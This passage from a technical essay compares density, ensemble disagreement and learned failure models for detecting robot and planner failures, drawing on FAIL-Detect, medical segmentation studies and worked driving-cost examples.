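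Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that ensembles outperformed single reward models, and did better when their members were pretrained separately instead of differing only in the final stage of training. But optimisation still exploited some errors because every member made them.

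## Which signal tracks failure and harm

Even a signal that stays reliable under a hard search can only warn of wrong predictions, and some accidents are predicted correctly. At a crash-test track, for example, half the recorded runs may end with a car hitting the same barrier. The collision is common in the log and every model predicts it accurately, so neither density nor disagreement gives a warning. Both signals can also raise false alarms. When a car passes a parked carnival float for the first time, the images are rare and the models may disagree about what the camera will show next, even though the road is clear.

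### Four driving situations

Suppose a planner chooses routes for a delivery car, and its reward depends only on travel time. A crash costs $100,000 and a safe detour costs $20. The table gives assumed figures for 10,000 drives, each involving one of four situations on the direct route.

| Situation | Drives | Chance of a crash | Expected crash cost per drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common and safe: clear motorway | 9,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.10 |
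| Common and dangerous: turn across fast traffic | 900 | 1 in 1,000 | $100 |
| Rare and safe: parked carnival float | 50 | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.10 |
| Rare and dangerous: ice on a bridge | 50 | 1 in 20 | $5,000 |

A detour is worth taking at the turn and on the ice. The next table totals the losses from crashes and detours under different rules.

| Rule for taking the detour | Detours | Total cost |
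|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | $340,905 |
| When density is low | 100 | $92,900 |
| When models disagree, if they disagree only about ice | 50 | $91,905 |
| When models disagree, if they all treat ice as dry road | 0 | $340,905 |
| When the expected crash cost exceeds $20 | 950 | $19,905 |

When the models disagree about the ice, using disagreement saves only $995 over using density, which causes needless detours around the float. Density is better by about $248,000 if the models share a wrong assumption about the ice. Neither signal flags the dangerous turn, which costs $72,000 more than detours would have. A heavier penalty wouldn't help, because the turn is common in the data and the models agree about it. The planner would avoid the turn without any caution signal if its reward included the cost of a crash and its model correctly predicted the odds of one.

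### Logs that contain only successes

Density can carry information about failure if engineers remove the failed runs from the log. Let $p(s)$ be the density of state $s$ in all runs, and $P(\text{success} \mid s)$ the chance that a run passing through $s$ succeeds. By Bayes' rule, the density in the successful runs is

$$p(s \mid \text{success}) = \frac{p(s)\,P(\text{success} \mid s)}{P(\text{success})}$$

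Taking logarithms gives

$$-\log p(s \mid \text{success}) = -\log p(s) \;-\; \log P(\text{success} \mid s) + \text{constant}$$

A penalty on low density now has one part for a state's rarity and another for its chance of failure. If 99% of runs fail once a cable starts to slip from a robot's gripper, the second part adds 4.6 to the penalty, as much as making the state 100 times rarer. At the dangerous turn, where 99.9% of drives succeed, it adds only 0.001. Density in a success-only log therefore helps detect failures that are almost certain or have already happened, but it is little help in choosing between actions with small risks.

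Removing failures from the data can also make an ensemble worse. If no crashes at the turn were recorded, every member would learn to predict that the turn always ends safely, and their predictions would agree.

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (Ho, Ginting et al., 2026) shows how much the choice of training records matters. The team filmed industrial gauges and trained one predictive model on videos of correct readings and another on videos of known misreadings, such as a partly hidden gauge. Known misreadings resemble only the second model's training videos, and videos with glare or blur resemble neither model's. When the team scored videos by the two models' prediction errors, with cut-offs at the 90% level, they correctly sorted about 91% of the correct readings, 91% of the known misreadings and 91% of the unfamiliar videos.

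In this case the familiar failures were more dangerous than the unfamiliar ones. A misreading could hide dangerous pressure, while glare only kept the robot from getting a reading. A density signal computed from all the videos of correct readings and misreadings would have accepted the misreadings and flagged the glare.

### FAIL-Detect

*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested nine scores on robots that learned tasks by imitating people. Its system, FAIL-Detect, monitors a robot as it works and raises an alarm when a score gets too high. The scores that need training are trained only on successful demonstrations.

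| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| logpZO | How unlikely the observation's noise code is |
| lopO | How unlikely the observation itself is |
| PCA-kmeans | Distance to the nearest of 64 cluster centres |
| RND | Error in copying a fixed random network |
| CFM | Curvature of the path from observation to noise |
| NatPN and DER | Uncertainty estimated by a single network |
| SPARC | How jerky the planned actions are |
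| STAC | How much consecutive action plans differ |

The alarm threshold changes during a run because scores vary even in successful runs. Xu and colleagues divided the robot's successful runs into two groups. They used the first to calculate the average score at each time step and the second to measure how far above that average successful runs tend to rise. The threshold is the average plus an allowance for this rise. If the average is 200 at step 50 and 300 at step 100, and the allowance is 60 throughout, the thresholds are 260 and 360. The allowance is set so that at most 5% of new successful runs of the same kind should trigger an alarm. Like other conformal cut-offs, these thresholds don't limit how many failures are missed.

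The four simulated tasks were placing a nut on a peg, moving a can, passing a hammer between two arms and assembling a frame. The team created unfamiliar conditions by moving the camera up 10 cm during a run. Real robots either folded a towel or set a fallen cup upright and wiped up the spill. The team disturbed the folding by pulling the towel. They created unfamiliar conditions by crumpling the towel and placing a spatula beside it, or by using a green cleaning towel instead of a white or grey one.

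Xu and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Random alarms would average 50%. The best score in each setting averaged about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robots. An engineer should expect lower accuracy, because these averages use whichever score turned out best in each setting.

LogpZO was the most consistent score. It ranked among the top three in 11 of 16 accuracy comparisons in simulation and 9 of 12 on real robots, where it came first in 7. RND ranked among the top three in 10 of the simulation comparisons and 8 of those on real robots. Half of the comparisons used a weighted accuracy that favours the rarer outcome. On the nut task, where 90% of runs succeeded, this measure gives 90% of the weight to catching failures, so false alarms hardly affect it.

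LogpZO was also among the three fastest scores in seven of eight simulated settings. STAC usually raised its alarm only after a successful run would have finished. On the nut task, its alarm came after 352 steps on average, while a successful run took 151. Replacing its constant threshold with a time-varying one cut this to 119 steps and raised weighted accuracy from 0.38 to 0.76. But on the can task, the same change lowered accuracy from 0.31 to 0.22.

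Part of STAC's delay comes from adding up its scores over the whole run. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, found that such totals distinguish failed runs mainly because those runs last longer. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) also uses cumulative scores for most of the detectors it compares, so its results may have the same weakness.

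### Why the flow-based score did well

LogpZO and lopO both use a normalizing flow that maps familiar observations to Gaussian noise. LopO computes the full likelihood of an observation, including how much the flow stretches space, which is hard to estimate in high dimensions. LogpZO leaves out the stretching and takes the squared length of the noise code $Z$:

$$\text{score} = \lVert Z \rVert^2, \qquad Z = O + f(O, 0)$$

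Here $O$ is the observation and $f(O,0)$ is the flow's estimate of the step from observation to noise. On the nut task, an observation has 274 numbers, so a familiar one should score about 274, with a standard deviation of 23. If an unfamiliar observation produces noise values twice as large as a familiar one does, it scores about 1,096. But if the values are half as large, it scores about 69 and looks safer than the training data, much as the grey images did under the Gaussian density model.

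The data probably helped as much as the formula. Successful demonstrations don't include a nut falling from the gripper partway to the peg, so this failure is also unfamiliar. In one example, the score rose sharply as the nut slipped. Xu and colleagues also noticed that the learned scores sometimes relied more on simple facts, such as whether the gripper was open, than on the camera images.

FAIL-Detect does not show whether density is better than disagreement, because none of its nine scores comes from an ensemble of dynamics models. Xu and colleagues left out ensembles because they take a lot of computation and because RND had done better in earlier work.

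Later tests found logpZO less reliable. In Römer and colleagues' study, its balanced accuracy averaged 69% over five tasks, ranging from 55% for pushing a T-shaped block to 92% for pushing a chair. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) tested five novelty scores, including logpZO, on a robot controller that succeeded in 40% of runs. The scores' balanced accuracies were 54% to 64% on tasks in the detectors' training data and 55% to 70% on new ones.

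### Density and disagreement on the same failures

The closest comparison of density with ensemble disagreement is in *OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), which added nine kinds of fault to a simulated lunar lander and measured how often a score was higher at a faulty step than at the same time in a normal flight. This was true 73% of the time for a kernel density estimate, 72% for ensemble disagreement and 87% for prediction error. However, a planner cannot know the prediction error in advance.

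These faults may or may not lead to crashes. For five of the nine kinds, the program altered the recording after the flight, so the fault could not have affected the landing. The small gap between density and disagreement is therefore weak evidence about which signal better tracks failure, and no evidence about which better tracks harm.

*Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (Ward, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested real failures where a two-armed robot dropped a cable in a data centre. A world model's uncertainty classified 92% of runs correctly, compared with 89% for logpZO and 88% for prediction error. The test set had only 16 runs, and the results varied by more than 6 percentage points between calibrations. The uncertainty was the spread predicted by a single model, so this study did not test disagreement between models either.

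In one of the cable runs, uncertainty rose before the robot dropped the cable but returned to normal once the cable was out of view, because empty grippers are common in the training data. A monitor that checked uncertainty only then would have missed the failure.

*Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection* (Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues, 2026) compared distance with disagreement among five networks that outline organs on MRI scans. A good score should let doctors review the worst outlines first, so the study measured how far the average error in the unreviewed scans exceeded the lowest that any review order could achieve.

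For prostate scans ranked within each hospital, this excess error was 7.3 percentage points for a distance based on the whole image, 3.7 for disagreement and 3.0 for a distance focused on the outlined organ. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. On brain scans, disagreement did slightly better than the organ-focused distance, and the difference was borderline significant.

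The whole-image distance mostly captured what a hospital's scans looked like, which didn't show whether a particular outline was correct. Two hospitals used a different type of scanner coil from the training hospital, but average overlap with the correct outlines was 18% at one and 89% at the other. A score can look good by ranking hospitals by difficulty even if it can't find the bad outlines within each hospital. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) found a related problem. A distance method ranked worse at finding actual failures than it had in its original publication, which mainly tested whether it could detect unfamiliar scans.

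*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) reports that ensembles detected most dangerous behaviour in a driving simulator without any false alarms. It compared them with MC-Dropout, another uncertainty method, so it doesn't show whether a density signal would have done as well.

The features used to measure distance may matter more than the choice between signals. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) studied failures in which a robot handles familiar objects incorrectly, such as by picking up the wrong item. It tracked each object and measured how far its path strayed from successful demonstrations and whether objects moved together as usual. This score reached an average precision of 0.81 on each of two datasets, while a score based on errors in predicting the objects' movements reached 0.62 and 0.65.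 The best existing method reached 0.44 and 0.35. The team chose tasks with rigid, easily distinguished objects, which suit this kind of tracking.

### The price of a false alarm

In FAIL-Detect's real-robot experiments, thresholds set under normal conditions often worked poorly under new ones. Most scores then marked nearly every run as a failure, including successful ones. The robot folded a crumpled towel successfully in 29 of 50 runs, so stopping every run would have prevented the 21 failures but also the 29 successes. Setting the threshold with successful runs from the new conditions helped, but it requires collecting those runs first. Xu and colleagues suggest some false alarms were reasonable, because the successful runs were often slow or jerky.

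*Foresight* (2026) trains its detector on both successes and failures, and warns that its control of false alarms depends on calibration data that match the conditions of use. *PREFAIL* (2026) notes that detectors based on unfamiliarity tend to flag runs as failures too early.

Römer and colleagues reduced false alarms with FIPER, a system that raises an alarm only if both the robot's observations look unfamiliar and its proposed actions are unusually scattered. The table uses their average detection rates over five tasks and assumes that 10 of every 100 runs would fail.

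| Alarm rule | Failures caught | Missed failures per 100 runs | False alarms per 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both warnings, constant thresholds | 59% | 4.1 | 11.7 |
| Both warnings, time-varying thresholds | 91% | 0.9 | 31.5 |
| Either warning, time-varying thresholds | 100% | 0 | 85.5 |

The first of these rules is best if a missed failure is less than about 6 times as bad as a false alarm, and the third is best if it is more than 60 times as bad. For a robot folding towels, the first rule may be enough. For one working near people, the third could be worth its many interruptions, although a robot that stops on 95% of its successful runs is barely usable.

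### What a cost or failure model adds

A planner can add a term for the predicted cost of harm to the usual penalised score, as Bista's sample code does:

$$\text{score} = \sum_t \big[\hat r(s_t,a_t) - \lambda\,u(s_t,a_t) - \mu\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\big]$$

Here $\hat c$ is the expected cost of harm at each step and $\mu$ is its weight. At the dangerous turn, $u$ is near zero but $\hat c$ is \$100, so the planner takes the detour. At the carnival float, $\hat c$ is only \$0.10, but a large $\lambda$ could still cause a needless detour.

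Learning $\hat c$ from records requires records that include harm. A log of 10,000 drives would contain 900 turns across fast traffic and 0.9 crashes on average, with a 41% chance of no crash. A log of only successful drives would contain no crashes. Engineers can instead write a cost rule by hand, such as a minimum gap to oncoming cars, but only for dangers they have thought of.

Labelled failures help most on familiar tasks. *FARM* (Pei, Luo and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to recognise failures from the internal states of a robot's world model. For tasks in its training data, a failed run scored higher than a successful one 84% of the time. The best distance score reached 77% and a version of logpZO 66%, though both also used recorded failures. On three new tasks, FARM fell to 66%, slightly below the 68% of a version of STAC that needs no failure labels. Training on 35 labelled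 runs per new task raised FARM to 76%.

A failure model therefore doesn't replace a caution signal in situations missing from its training data. UNISafe combines the two, and its uncertainty signal mattered most when the data contained few collisions. Ho and colleagues' inspection robot also uses the difference to choose its next action. It records a gauge for a later visit when it recognises a known misreading, and it zooms in and tries again when a distant gauge looks blurred.
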